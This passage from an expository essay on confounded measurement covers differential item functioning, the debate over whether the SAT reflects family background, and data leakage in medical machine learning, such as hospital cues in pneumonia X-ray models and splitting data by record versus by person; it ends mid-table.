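ETS then converts the ratio to its delta scale of difficulty. The technical guide *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* gives the conversion as 4/1.7, or about 2.35, times the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. A negative value means the question is harder for the focal group. Here the odds ratio is 2.67, its logarithm is 0.98, and the result is about −2.3.

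Paek and Holland (2025) describe the three classes that ETS uses: A for negligible DIF, B for medium and C for large. A question belongs in class C if its delta is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly beyond 1.0. A delta of −2.3 is easily large enough. With only 200 people, though, its significance is borderline, because the standard error is about 0.76 and the estimate is only 1.7 standard errors beyond 1.0. Five bands with the same figures would reduce the standard error to about 0.34 and leave little doubt.

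A question in class C is suspicious, but it may not be leaking. If one group of students has never studied geometry, a geometry question in a mathematics test may well show DIF against them, even though it measures something the test should cover. Someone has to read the question and decide whether the extra difficulty comes from what the test is meant to measure.

### When every question carries the same advantage

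Macdonald had matched children by score as early as 1957. Among the 1,000 children he studied, average scores fell steadily across five social classes, from the upper middle class to the lower working class. When he compared children from those two classes who had the same total scores, he found no sound evidence that they differed on any individual question.

The result would look the same whether background gave nobody an unfair advantage on this test or helped equally with every question, because in the second case the total score would contain the advantage too.

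Suppose two equally able girls take a test of 50 equally difficult questions. The one with educated parents gets 80% right and the other gets 60%, so they score 40 and 30. At equal ability, the odds ratio is 2.67 on every question, as in the example above. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure instead matches girls by total score. It compares the girl who scored 40 with girls from less educated homes who also scored 40, and who must be more able than she is. They all get 80% of the questions right, so the odds ratio is 1 and all 50 questions fall in class A.

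In a common statistical model of tests, the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Adding the same bonus to every question has the same effect on the answers as adding it to ability, so no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish the two. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, recounts that Holland and Thayer used this model to show when a question that works identically in two groups will pass their check. Their result applies to single questions and leaves open what the total score measures.

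Matching can even lead a tester to blame the wrong questions. If 45 of the 50 questions carry the advantage and five do not, the girl with educated parents now scores 39 (45 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6), and the tester matches her with girls who get 78% right on every question. On the 45 leaking questions she is ahead by only 80% to 78%, a negligible delta of about 0.3. On the five sound questions she is behind by 60% to 78%, a delta of about 2.0. That is large enough for class C, so a test maker following the procedure mechanically would throw out the only sound questions.

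Jensen (1977), in a study of cultural bias in the Wonderlic Personnel Test, thought it unlikely that all the items in a varied test would be equally biased, so bias should show up as a different pattern of easy and hard items in each group. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that bias is perfectly even, and Stone's vocabulary results suggest that background does help more with some items than with others. But an uneven bias can still have a large common part. If the bonus from background varies between 0.8 and 1.2 on the log-odds scale, the procedure detects only how far each question departs from the average of about 1.0. The largest departure, 0.2, is about half a delta, so every question would still pass.

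### SAT reading questions without the passages

Detecting an advantage common to every question requires evidence other than the total score. One source is a partial-input test, which withholds part of a question to see whether people can still find the answer. On a reading test, the obvious part to withhold is the passage. Researchers later ran the same check on AI models.

In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave American college students the reading questions with and without the passages. Each question had five possible answers, and students without the passages scored well above the 20% or so expected from blind guessing. Those who did better without the passages also tended to have higher SAT verbal scores, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard in normal use. Katz and colleagues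 concluded that the reading task substantially measured things unrelated to reading comprehension.

Some of the students' right answers must still have been luck. If a group scored 40% on such a test, say, and guessed blindly whenever it had no idea, it would have worked out about a quarter of the answers, since 25% plus a fifth of the remaining 75% makes 40%. A student might work out an answer by already knowing the subject, ruling out implausible choices, or noticing that another question gives it away. Prior knowledge would often come from home or school. Spotting a clue in another question requires some verbal reasoning, which the makers of a verbal test might want to measure, though not as reading comprehension.

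ETS researchers disputed the conclusion. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, Freedle and Kostin (1994) tried to predict how hard each reading question was from 65 features, 46 of the passage and 19 of the question. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the reply from Katz's side, the passage features accounted for a substantial part of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features for little. Freedle and Kostin concluded that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated the role of factors outside the passage.

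The two sides were partly explaining different things. Freedle and Kostin explained why some questions are harder than others, but the most worrying finding for the SAT was about why some students score higher than others. A dense passage can make a question harder for everybody, while the students who do best on it are still the ones who would have guessed best without it. The ETS analysis also raises a statistical concern, because 46 features are more likely than 19 to fit the data by luck. In their reply, Katz's side stressed the high correlation between performance with the passages and performance without them, which an analysis of question difficulty doesn't account for.

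Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, later reanalysed several of the critical studies and examined how the other questions in a set help people guess. This affects how large the problem is, because five questions about one missing passage may together reveal much of its content. A student who pieces the passage together from them is doing something closer to reading than the phrase "without the passage" suggests.

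By then ETS had tested the redesigned SAT, which was due to replace the old one in March 1994. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, conceded that people can answer some reading questions without the passage, even on carefully constructed tests such as the SAT. According to Education Week (1994), they gave the new questions without passages to 350 high school juniors and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the full test in trials in 1990 and 1991. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the students who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions.

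The passages clearly helped, so the questions did measure some reading. But if a passage added at most 21 points on any question, students in an ordinary sitting could have gotten a large share of their right answers without it. The comparison is also rougher than a random split, since the juniors may have differed from the trial students in ability or effort.

The redesign evidently did not stop students from answering questions without the passages. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, used two parallel forms of the redesigned test, with and without the passages. Without them, students again did much better than chance, and their scores again correlated strongly with their SAT verbal scores. The item analysis classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

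None of these results shows that the leak favoured children from educated homes. The correlation with verbal scores could arise because well-read families supplied the missing knowledge, or because able students from any family were good at working out answers from clues. Comparing the no-passage scores of students with equal reading ability but different homes would help to separate these explanations, if the measure of reading ability did not have the same leak.

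## 2001 to 2026: Do admissions tests measure ability or family background?

In 2001 Richard Atkinson, then president of the University of California (UC), recommended that UC drop the SAT from its admissions criteria. UC kept the test, but his proposal helped bring about another redesign in 2005. Critics like Atkinson objected that the total score mostly reflected how well off an applicant's family was. They could make this objection without showing that any particular question was unfair.

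*The Role of Admissions Test Scores, Socioeconomic Status, and High School Grades* (Zwick, 2012) quotes several critics who say that admissions tests measure family wealth. The Harvard law professor Lani Guinier wanted to rename the SAT a "wealth test", and the writer Alfie Kohn claimed that its verbal section measured the size of students' houses. Average scores appear to support these critics. In 2011, students from families with incomes above $200,000 averaged 586 in mathematics, while those from families with incomes below $20,000 averaged 460. The gap was 1.1 standard deviations in mathematics and slightly larger in reading and writing.

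Critics often say that richer students score higher on the SAT because the test covers topics that their families talk about and schools don't teach, or because their families buy coaching. Zwick checked both explanations against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of school subjects that nobody coaches for because pupils get no individual scores. Children too well off to qualify for subsidised school lunches still scored 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than those who qualified.

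The NAEP gap is larger than it looks, because the SAT figures compare the richest 7% of test takers with the poorest 13%, while the lunch programme splits children roughly in half. If test scores and family circumstances both follow bell curves, the gaps imply a correlation between them of about 0.47 for NAEP and 0.32 for the SAT. The comparison is rough, because students choose to take the SAT, while NAEP samples from all students. Still, coaching and odd content can hardly be the main reason for the SAT gap if NAEP, which involves neither, shows a gap at least as large. The same background advantage could still inflate scores on both tests. Zwick worked for ETS, and the College Board, which owns the SAT, supplied data and money for some of the research she cites.

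### The case that the SAT stands in for background

Colleges usually defend the SAT by showing that it predicts first-year grades. Rothstein (2026), in *University of California admissions and the SAT*, replies that the same reasoning would justify asking applicants about the value of their parents' car or the rules of lacrosse. Answers to both questions correlate with family income, which correlates with college grades. A college therefore can't tell from predictive validity alone whether a measure captures preparation or only identifies students from prosperous homes.

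Jesse Rothstein, an economist at UC Berkeley, tried to separate ability from family background in *College performance predictions and the SAT* (2004), using UC data from the 1990s. He predicted first-year grades from SAT scores and high school grades, then added each student's race and the demographic make-up of the high school. The SAT coefficient (the change in predicted grades per unit of score when the other variables stay fixed) fell from 0.906 to 0.725, while the coefficient for high school grades rose slightly, from 0.583 to 0.604.

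A general rule explains the fall:

coefficient without background = coefficient with background + g × d

Here g is the difference that background makes to college grades among students with the same SAT scores and school grades, and d is how steeply background rises with SAT scores among students with the same school grades. If either is zero, leaving background out does not change the SAT coefficient. In Rothstein's data their product is 0.906 − 0.725 = 0.181, so about a fifth of the SAT coefficient in the simpler model is due to background.

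### Sackett's partial correlation

Sackett, Kuncel and colleagues (2009), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Relationship between the SAT® and Freshman GPA*, examined the claim that the SAT measures only socioeconomic status (usually some combination of parents' education and income) and predicts grades only for that reason. Across 41 colleges, they estimated a correlation of 0.42 between socioeconomic status and SAT scores, and 0.47 between SAT scores and first-year grades. Controlling for socioeconomic status reduced the correlation between SAT scores and grades only slightly, to 0.44.

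They used a partial correlation. In effect, it takes the part of each student's SAT score that status doesn't predict, does the same for grades, and correlates what is left. With x for the SAT, y for grades and z for status, the formula is

r(xy, controlling for z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

The correlation between status and grades, r_yz, can be inferred by running the formula backwards from 0.44. It must lie between about 0.17 and 0.20, and 0.19 fits well:

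(0.47 − 0.42 × 0.19) ÷ √[(1 − 0.1764)(1 − 0.0361)] = 0.390 ÷ 0.891 = 0.44

Status by itself would create a correlation of only 0.42 × 0.19, or 0.08, between scores and grades. To account for all of the 0.47, status would need a correlation with grades of 0.47 ÷ 0.42, or 1.12, and no correlation can exceed 1. So the SAT cannot be merely a wealth test, at least if wealth means status as Sackett and colleagues measured it. Similarly, the University of California (2020) found that test scores and high school grades still correlated at between 0.30 and 0.51 across high schools after it controlled for family income and parents' education.

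The inferred figure of 0.19 is also very close to 0.42 × 0.47, or 0.20, the correlation we would expect if family status affected college grades only through whatever the SAT measures. This match suggests that well-off students arrive with more of something that colleges reward, and that the SAT measures most of it. Sackett held roughly this view. In 2012 he told Inside Higher Ed that the SAT reflects "real differences in learning and skill acquisition".

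The College Board published the 2009 report and paid for the larger study that followed, and Sackett was a consultant to the Board. Saul Geiser, a UC researcher and critic of the SAT, thought this inevitably created the appearance of a conflict of interest. Sackett answered that his contract kept the College Board out of the research. Funding doesn't change the arithmetic, but a sponsor might well prefer one research question to another, and much of this dispute depends on which question is asked.

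### Why the two analyses differ

Rothstein and Sackett and colleagues can both be right, because Rothstein asked whether the usual model overstates the SAT's contribution, while Sackett and colleagues asked whether that contribution disappears. Rothstein's SAT coefficient was still 80% of its original size after he controlled for background, which refutes the claim that the SAT is a "wealth test" about as well as Sackett's figures do.

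Their controls also differed, since Sackett's measure describes a student's own family and Rothstein's controls include the other students at the school. Suppose that two high schools send equal numbers of students to a college, with average SAT scores of 1100 and 1300 and a standard deviation of 100 within each school. Within each school, students who score 100 points higher have college GPAs that average 0.10 higher. The 200-point gap between the schools should then mean a GPA gap of 0.20, but the actual gap is 0.40 because the stronger school also teaches its students to write essays. A researcher who ignores the schools will find that GPA rises by 0.15 per 100 points, since half of the variance in scores lies within schools and half between them. Comparing students from the same school lowers this to 0.10. Controlling for family income would lower it less, because a poor student at the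 stronger school gets the essay lessons too.

Atkinson and Geiser also complained that the 2009 analysis left out high school grades. A college already knows an applicant's grades, so it only needs to know what the SAT adds. Sackett's team addressed this in *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships* (2012), which covers 143,606 students at 110 colleges and compares them with the UC data. Adding the SAT to high school grades still improved predictions of college grades, and controlling for socioeconomic status made little difference. Their follow-up, *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Freshman Grade Relationships* (2016), repeated the analysis separately for men, women and several racial groups, with similar results.

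Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how each side measures the drop in the SAT's effect after controlling for background. Rothstein tends to compare the SAT coefficient with the one for high school grades. In UC data from 2015, he reports that controls for background reduced the SAT's effect relative to grades by 42%. But the SAT coefficient fell only from 0.38 to 0.34. Most of the 42% comes from a rise in the coefficient for grades, from 0.22 to 0.34. The controls also included the student's campus and major. The change is a good reason to give school grades more weight, but much weaker evidence that the SAT measures income.

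Then there is range restriction, which already complicated the studies of foster children. A college sees grades only for students who enrolled, and their scores vary less than those of everyone who took the test, so Sackett and colleagues corrected the correlation at each college. Rothstein doubts that such corrections are enough, because admissions staff also choose on things that researchers can't see. He compares this to basketball. Height matters a great deal in the game but correlates only weakly with performance among professionals, because a short player has to be exceptionally good at everything else to get in. Similarly, a student whom a college admits despite a low SAT score probably has some other strength. In 2004 he argued that no assumption about selection could justify the methods in most SAT studies, and his own method made the SAT's contribution about 20% smaller than theirs.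 (This reduction is separate from the 20% fall after he controlled for background.)

### Are high school grades any cleaner?

Rothstein prefers high school grades partly because they differ less between rich and poor students. Zwick doubts that this smaller difference makes grades fairer. She and Jennifer Green studied nearly 100,000 students from more than 7,000 high schools. Among the white students, family income correlated with SAT mathematics scores at 0.24 and with school grades at only 0.10. When they averaged the correlations within each high school, the correlation for SAT mathematics fell to 0.15, while the one for grades stayed at 0.10.

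Each school grades its students mainly against one another, so an A from a weak school looks the same as an A from a strong one. Grades then correlate less with income because they hide differences between schools, including differences in what students have learned.

Zwick and Igor Himelfarb predicted the college grades of about 71,000 students. Predictions based on high school grades alone were too high by an average of a quarter of a grade point for Black students and a fifth of a point for Latino students. Adding SAT scores cut these errors to 0.12 and 0.09, and adding an index of the high school's socioeconomic status cut them further, to 0.09 and 0.03. Most of these students had attended poorer schools, where Zwick believes grading is more lenient and teaching is worse. A college that used only school grades would therefore replace the confounds in test scores with differences in grading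 and teaching between schools.

### Controls that remove too little or too much

Controlling for a confound fully removes its influence only if the researcher has measured it well. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Hot weather increases both, so they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, because the ratings have a reliability of 0.40 (only 40% of their variation reflects the real temperature). A careless analyst would conclude from the remaining correlation that ice cream sales contribute to the deaths.

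A bigger sample makes this mistake more likely, because it lets the analyst detect the leftover correlation with more confidence. In a study of 143,606 students, the fact that the SAT's contribution is still statistically significant is therefore weak evidence. The size of the contribution is more informative, and the formula can show how much a poor measure of status might distort it. If errors in measuring status are random, dividing r_xz × r_yz, r_xz² and r_yz² by the reliability corrects for them. With the correlations above, Sackett's 0.44 becomes 0.43 at a reliability of 0.8, 0.41 at 0.6 and 0.38 at 0.4. Westfall and Yarkoni note that researchers who control for status hardly ever report its reliability. Even so, random error would have to be implausibly large to change the conclusion.

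More worryingly, socioeconomic status may be the wrong thing to measure. An index of education and income gives a mathematician and a dentist similar scores, and it doesn't record which of them does puzzles with their children. Correcting the index for random error won't capture an advantage it doesn't measure.

The opposite danger is that controlling for socioeconomic status removes real skill. If educated parents teach their children algebra, and algebra raises both SAT scores and college grades, then status affects scores partly through algebra, and the control removes some of that skill. Researchers can't detect this from the statistics alone. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) explains that a confounder and a mediator (a step on the path from cause to effect) can produce the same table of correlations, and that researchers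 use the same test for both.

Rothstein's controls lowered the SAT coefficient by 0.181, and this drop is ambiguous for the same reason. Some of it may reflect an advantage that ought not to count, and some may reflect four years of better chemistry lessons. Whether the lessons should count depends on what the college means to claim, as with the skill that the mathematician's daughter learned at home. A control that removes the effect of the lessons will also remove any aptitude that correlates with status.

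### Parents' education and mathematics in Madrid

Evidence on younger children gives some idea of how much parents contribute to scores and for how long. Aymeric, Lavaine and Magdalou (2025), in *Parental environment and student achievement*, used exams that the Madrid region gave all its pupils at about ages 8, 11 and 15 between 2016 and 2019. They compared children with at least one parent who had a university degree to children whose parents had both left school before the eleventh grade. Among pupils at the same school, and after controls for other features of the child and household, the graduates' children scored 29.7 points higher in mathematics on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. That difference would move an average child to about the 62nd percentile.

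The advantage was larger in literature and larger still in English. In mathematics it was smaller among the 15-year-olds than among the younger children, while in English it kept growing with age. For the mathematician's daughter, this would mean that her classmates catch up with part of her early lead. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because the researchers compared different children at each age, on different tests. Only about half of the parents returned the questionnaire, and those with little schooling who did may have been unusually interested in their children's education, which would make the gap look too small.

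Aymeric and colleagues also used the historical gap between men's and women's university attendance in the parents' countries of origin to argue that parents' education causes the higher scores. That gap affects how much education parents received, but it could also affect children's scores in other ways, such as through what families expect of their daughters. Parents' education is also only a rough measure of their own mathematical skill. The Madrid results show that the advantage is substantial even within a school, but not how much of it comes from mathematical skill and how much from practice at taking exams.

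### Selective colleges bring the test back

Nearly all American colleges that still required test scores made them optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. By March 2025, eight of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) had announced that they would require them again. Part of the case for this came from researchers connected with Opportunity Insights, a group of economists who study social mobility. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,620 students who entered several of these colleges between 2017 and 2023. Foundations funded the study, not the College Board, but three of the four researchers work at Dartmouth, which had brought the test back.

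Among students of similar background, those with a perfect SAT score earned first-year grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those who scored 1200. The difference between a perfect high school average and one of 3.2 predicted a gap of less than 0.1 points in first-year grades. Rothstein maintains that high school grades predict better than the SAT in almost every setting, so these colleges seem to be an exception. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation may make high school grades least informative among top applicants, many of whom already have an average close to 4.0.

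Rothstein reads the same study as support for his side, because the SAT coefficient falls when the researchers add their controls. He makes the same point about an earlier study by Chetty, Deming and Friedman, which predicted who would go on to work at a prestigious firm. The units differ from row to row in this table, so only the changes within a row mean anything:

| Students | SAT coefficient, before and after controls | Fall | Coefficient for high school grades, before and after |
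|---|---|---|---|
| UC, 1990s | 0.906 to 0.725 | 20% | 0.583 to 0.604 |
| UC, 2015 | 0.38 to 0.34 | 11% | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| Ivy-Plus, first-year grades | 0.166 to 0.099 | 41% | 0.105 to 0.154 |
| Ivy-Plus, prestigious employer | 0.207 to 0.131 | 37% | 0.037 to 0.156 |

Rothstein concludes that the SAT predicts college grades "in large part" because it measures family income. That seems too strong for UC, where the coefficient fell by between a tenth and a fifth. The falls at the Ivy-Plus colleges are large, but some of the controls there don't measure family background. The controls for first-year grades include whether the college recruited the student as an athlete, and recruited athletes may well have lower scores and lower grades for reasons unrelated to income. The final step also compares students from the same high school, so it relies on high schools that send at least two students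 to these colleges, and few of those high schools can be poor.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for inflated scores more directly. If coaching had raised well-off students' scores without making them better prepared, poorer students with the same scores should have done better in college, but they didn't. At an SAT score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools earned grades 0.03 lower, which is within the margin of error, and students whose parents had not been to college earned grades 0.07 lower.

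This is good evidence against a large leak, but a small one could go undetected. In the example of the mathematicians' children, luck makes up a fifth of the variance in scores within each group, and the mathematicians' children are 0.3 more able on average. With no leak, they would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 more able than other children with the same score. A leak of size b lowers that advantage by 0.8 × b. The two effects cancel when b is 0.075, and a college would then see no difference between the groups despite the leak. The leak of 1.0 in the example would leave the mathematicians' children 0.74 behind, a gap the college would easily notice.

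The check also works only if college grades are free of the same advantage, but professors may favor a well-spoken student, just as the girl's later teachers might. If this raises grades about as much as coaching raises scores, scores will predict grades equally well for rich and poor students, and the check will detect neither advantage.

### The argument returns to California

UC's governing board voted in 2020 to stop considering the SAT. In 2026 a group of UC professors, many of them in science and engineering, published open letters asking for it back because they found new students poorly prepared. In a brief replying to them, Rothstein agrees that preparation seems to have declined, but points out that the decline is national. The average eighth-grade mathematics score today would have been at about the 35th percentile in 2013. First-year students who entered UC in 2024 were more likely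 to return for a second year than those who entered in 2018 or 2019. That is reassuring about whether students cope, but students can still return after failing a course such as calculus.

Rothstein also disputes a claim that the test helps poor applicants. Researchers at Dartmouth found that some disadvantaged applicants withheld scores that would have improved their chances. Using their estimates, Rothstein calculates that requiring scores would raise the admission rate by 1.6 percentage points for disadvantaged applicants with high scores and lower it by 0.8 points for those with low scores. Low scorers appear to be more than three times as numerous, so for every 100 high scorers, disadvantaged applicants would gain 1.6 places and lose at least 2.4. He guessed the ratio from the standard errors because the Dartmouth researchers declined to give him exact numbers.

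UC is unusually well placed to improve on this evidence. It has admitted students since 2021 without seeing their scores, and many of them probably took the SAT anyway for applications elsewhere. If the College Board matched those scores to UC grades, researchers could measure how well the test predicts grades among students admitted without it. The sample could still be biased, because poorer students may be less likely to have taken the test, but the distortion from using scores to select students would be much smaller.

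## 2008 to 2026: Medical and scientific models that recognised the patient or the hospital

An admissions office can't tell whether its test predicted students' grades until the grades come in. Developers of machine learning models can check their predictions sooner by testing the model on cases with known answers that they held back from training.

Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. For a pneumonia detector, the examples are chest X-rays, each labelled as showing pneumonia or not. The developers fit the model to some of the X-rays, the *training data*, and score it on the rest, the *test data*. A model that had only memorised its training X-rays would do badly on the test data. When examples are scarce, researchers often use *cross-validation*, which means repeating the split several times with a different part held out each time and averaging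 the scores.

Testing a model on held-out X-rays protects against memorised answers, but X-rays from the same hospital still share its machines, labelling habits and mix of patients. If any of these correlate with the diagnosis, the model can score well by recognising where a case came from. A fresh batch of X-rays from that hospital will give the same high score, so the developers may not notice the problem until someone uses the model elsewhere.

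Researchers usually score such models by AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

Siemens Medical Solutions set a breast cancer detection problem for the 2008 KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining contest. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), whose team won, describe the data in *Breast Cancer Identification*. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on their mammograms and described each with 117 unexplained measurements. Each patient also had an identification number, which should have had no relation to whether she had cancer.

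| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The same pattern held in the test data, so the winners gave their model the patient's number group. In the first task, contestants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. On the team's own held-out data, adding the number group raised the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, out of a possible 0.1. This means the model went from finding about 83% of the patients with cancer to about 88%, at the false-alarm rate the contest allowed.

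The second task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer disqualified the list. Without the numbers, the team's rankings typically reached a patient with cancer within about 200 names. With the numbers, the rankings typically got to around 1,100 names before this happened. The leak made the list about five times as long, although it had added only five percentage points on the first task.

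Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues predicted a patient's number group from the 117 measurements, using only harmless spots because cancerous ones would have revealed the group. They identified the first group with an AUC of 0.865 and the last with 0.75. The mammograms evidently differed between groups, so even contestants who never looked at the numbers probably had inflated scores. The winners guessed that Siemens had combined records from different institutions. The organisers later explained that they had taken cases from different time periods to get more examples of cancer.

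Deleting the answer from the data can also create a leak. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe another contest the same team won in 2008, about pneumonia that patients catch in hospital. The organisers had to delete the diagnosis from every table that contained it, and the deletions left a recognisable pattern of gaps. The team estimated that this pattern alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole entry scored 0.83. The winners scored 0.88, and got the same result when they left out the variable they had built from the gaps. They concluded that their software had probably picked up the pattern in another way.

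### X-rays that showed which hospital took them

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* how much such a leak could inflate a score. They trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept all of a patient's X-rays on one side of the split, so the model could not score by recognising patients. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals together, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

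Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, has an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test data came from Mount Sinai, as did about 20% of the other X-rays. If we draw one X-ray from each group at random, the rule ranks them correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which happens 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of the time. In another 25% of draws, both come from the same hospital, so their order is random and is correct half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.74 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

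When the model was tested on one hospital's patients at a time, so that recognising the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score was higher, at 0.931, because most of its comparisons were between patients from different hospitals and, judging by the figures, the model got nearly all of those right. A doctor at Mount Sinai should expect 0.805, since she ranks only Mount Sinai patients.

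Combining the hospitals' X-rays did not necessarily make the model worse. The combined model scored 0.815 in Indiana, while models trained on one hospital's X-rays scored 0.725 and 0.756. All three figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate model to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

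This proves only that the pneumonia model could have used the hospital as a cue. To find out whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
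|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the model scored almost the same in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored at the training hospitals and the worse it tended to score in Indiana. Zech and colleagues had changed the suspected cue and kept the task the same, as Pfungst did with the horse. This is much stronger evidence that the model used the cue than a drop in its score at another hospital would be.

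Some of what the model picked up could be legitimate information. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A nurse deciding whom to check first might reasonably use the type of scanner as a clue, but it is a leak if the hospital claims that the model can detect pneumonia in a lung. Labelling also explains some of the gap between the hospitals, because the Mount Sinai labels counted X-rays on which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

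Testing a model at another hospital doesn't expose every confound. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well at any hospital that uses chest tubes, but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have one yet.

### Splitting by recording or by person

Recognising the patient can be an even more direct leak. Researchers who diagnose illness from phones and wearable sensors usually have many recordings of each person. If they split the data by record, assigning each recording at random, the same people appear in both the training and test data. Splitting by person keeps all of someone's recordings in one set or the other.

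Suppose ten people, five with Parkinson's disease and five without, each record their voice ten times. A model can tell the ten voices apart perfectly but can't detect any sign of the disease. It diagnoses a recording by finding the most similar voice in the training data and copying that person's diagnosis.

- **By record:** each of ten rounds holds out one recording from every person and trains on the other 90. The most similar voice is always the same person's, so the model copies the right diagnosis and scores 100 out of 100.
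- **By person:** each of five rounds holds out one ill and one healthy person and trains on the other eight, four of whom are ill. The model has no recordings of the two new voices, and the closest match is as likely to be ill as healthy. The expected score is 50 out of 100.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared splitting by record with splitting by person on real recordings from phone sensors. Thirty people sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs, and the model had to name the activity. Splitting by record gave an error rate of about 2%, even with only two people. Splitting by person gave 27% with two people and 9% with 30, or about 7% when the model was trained on all but one person in each round.

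Everybody had done all six activities, so identifying the person could not reveal the answer as it does in the voice example. Having other recordings of the same person still helped a great deal, presumably because each person walks and sits in their own way.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 (45%) had split their data by record. Among the papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13% for those that split by person. The papers covered different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups of papers about equally often.

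Two reviewers of the paper by Saeb's team were less sure that splitting the data by person was the right remedy. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out the disagreement and includes a reply from Saeb's team. Max Little argued that splitting by person can make a model look worse than it is. People's recordings often differ so much that leaving out one person removes part of the pattern the model needs to learn, so no model could be expected to do well on that person.

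Saeb's team replied that a doctor who diagnoses new patients has no earlier recordings of them, so the test should not include any either. They joked that splitting by record would let a model diagnose Parkinson's from the length of people's noses. They seem right about this use, because the model will be used on unfamiliar patients. But Little's objection matters in small studies. The fall from 27% to 9% in Saeb's data suggests that a test on a few people can badly underestimate what the same method would achieve with more people.

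Testing on few people also makes the score unreliable. In the voice example, the model is likely to give all of a person's recordings the same diagnosis, so its score depends on roughly ten diagnoses, one per person. A model that guessed each diagnosis at random, with even odds, would score 80% or more about one time in eighteen.

Little's other objection was that splitting by person leaves most confounds in place. If the five people with Parkinson's are all over 60 and the five healthy people are all under 40, a model that detects only age from a voice will score 100% under either split. Worse, people may trust the result because the researchers followed the recommended procedure. A confound also remained in the pneumonia study, where Zech and colleagues had separated the patients but information about the hospital still leaked.

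Little suggested trying both splits and treating an unexpected difference in the results as a sign that the model is identifying individual people. This would immediately reveal the problem in the voice model, but not in the one that detects age. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, thought the right split depends on how doctors will use the model. If they will use it to follow existing patients, researchers can train it on those patients' earlier recordings and should test it on the later ones.

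### Leakage across the sciences

Researchers in many fields had been finding such mistakes separately. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in total. (Their 2022 preprint gave a figure of 329.) They sorted the mistakes into eight types:

| Problem | Type | What goes wrong |
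|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not separate | No test data | Researchers score the model on the data they fitted it to |
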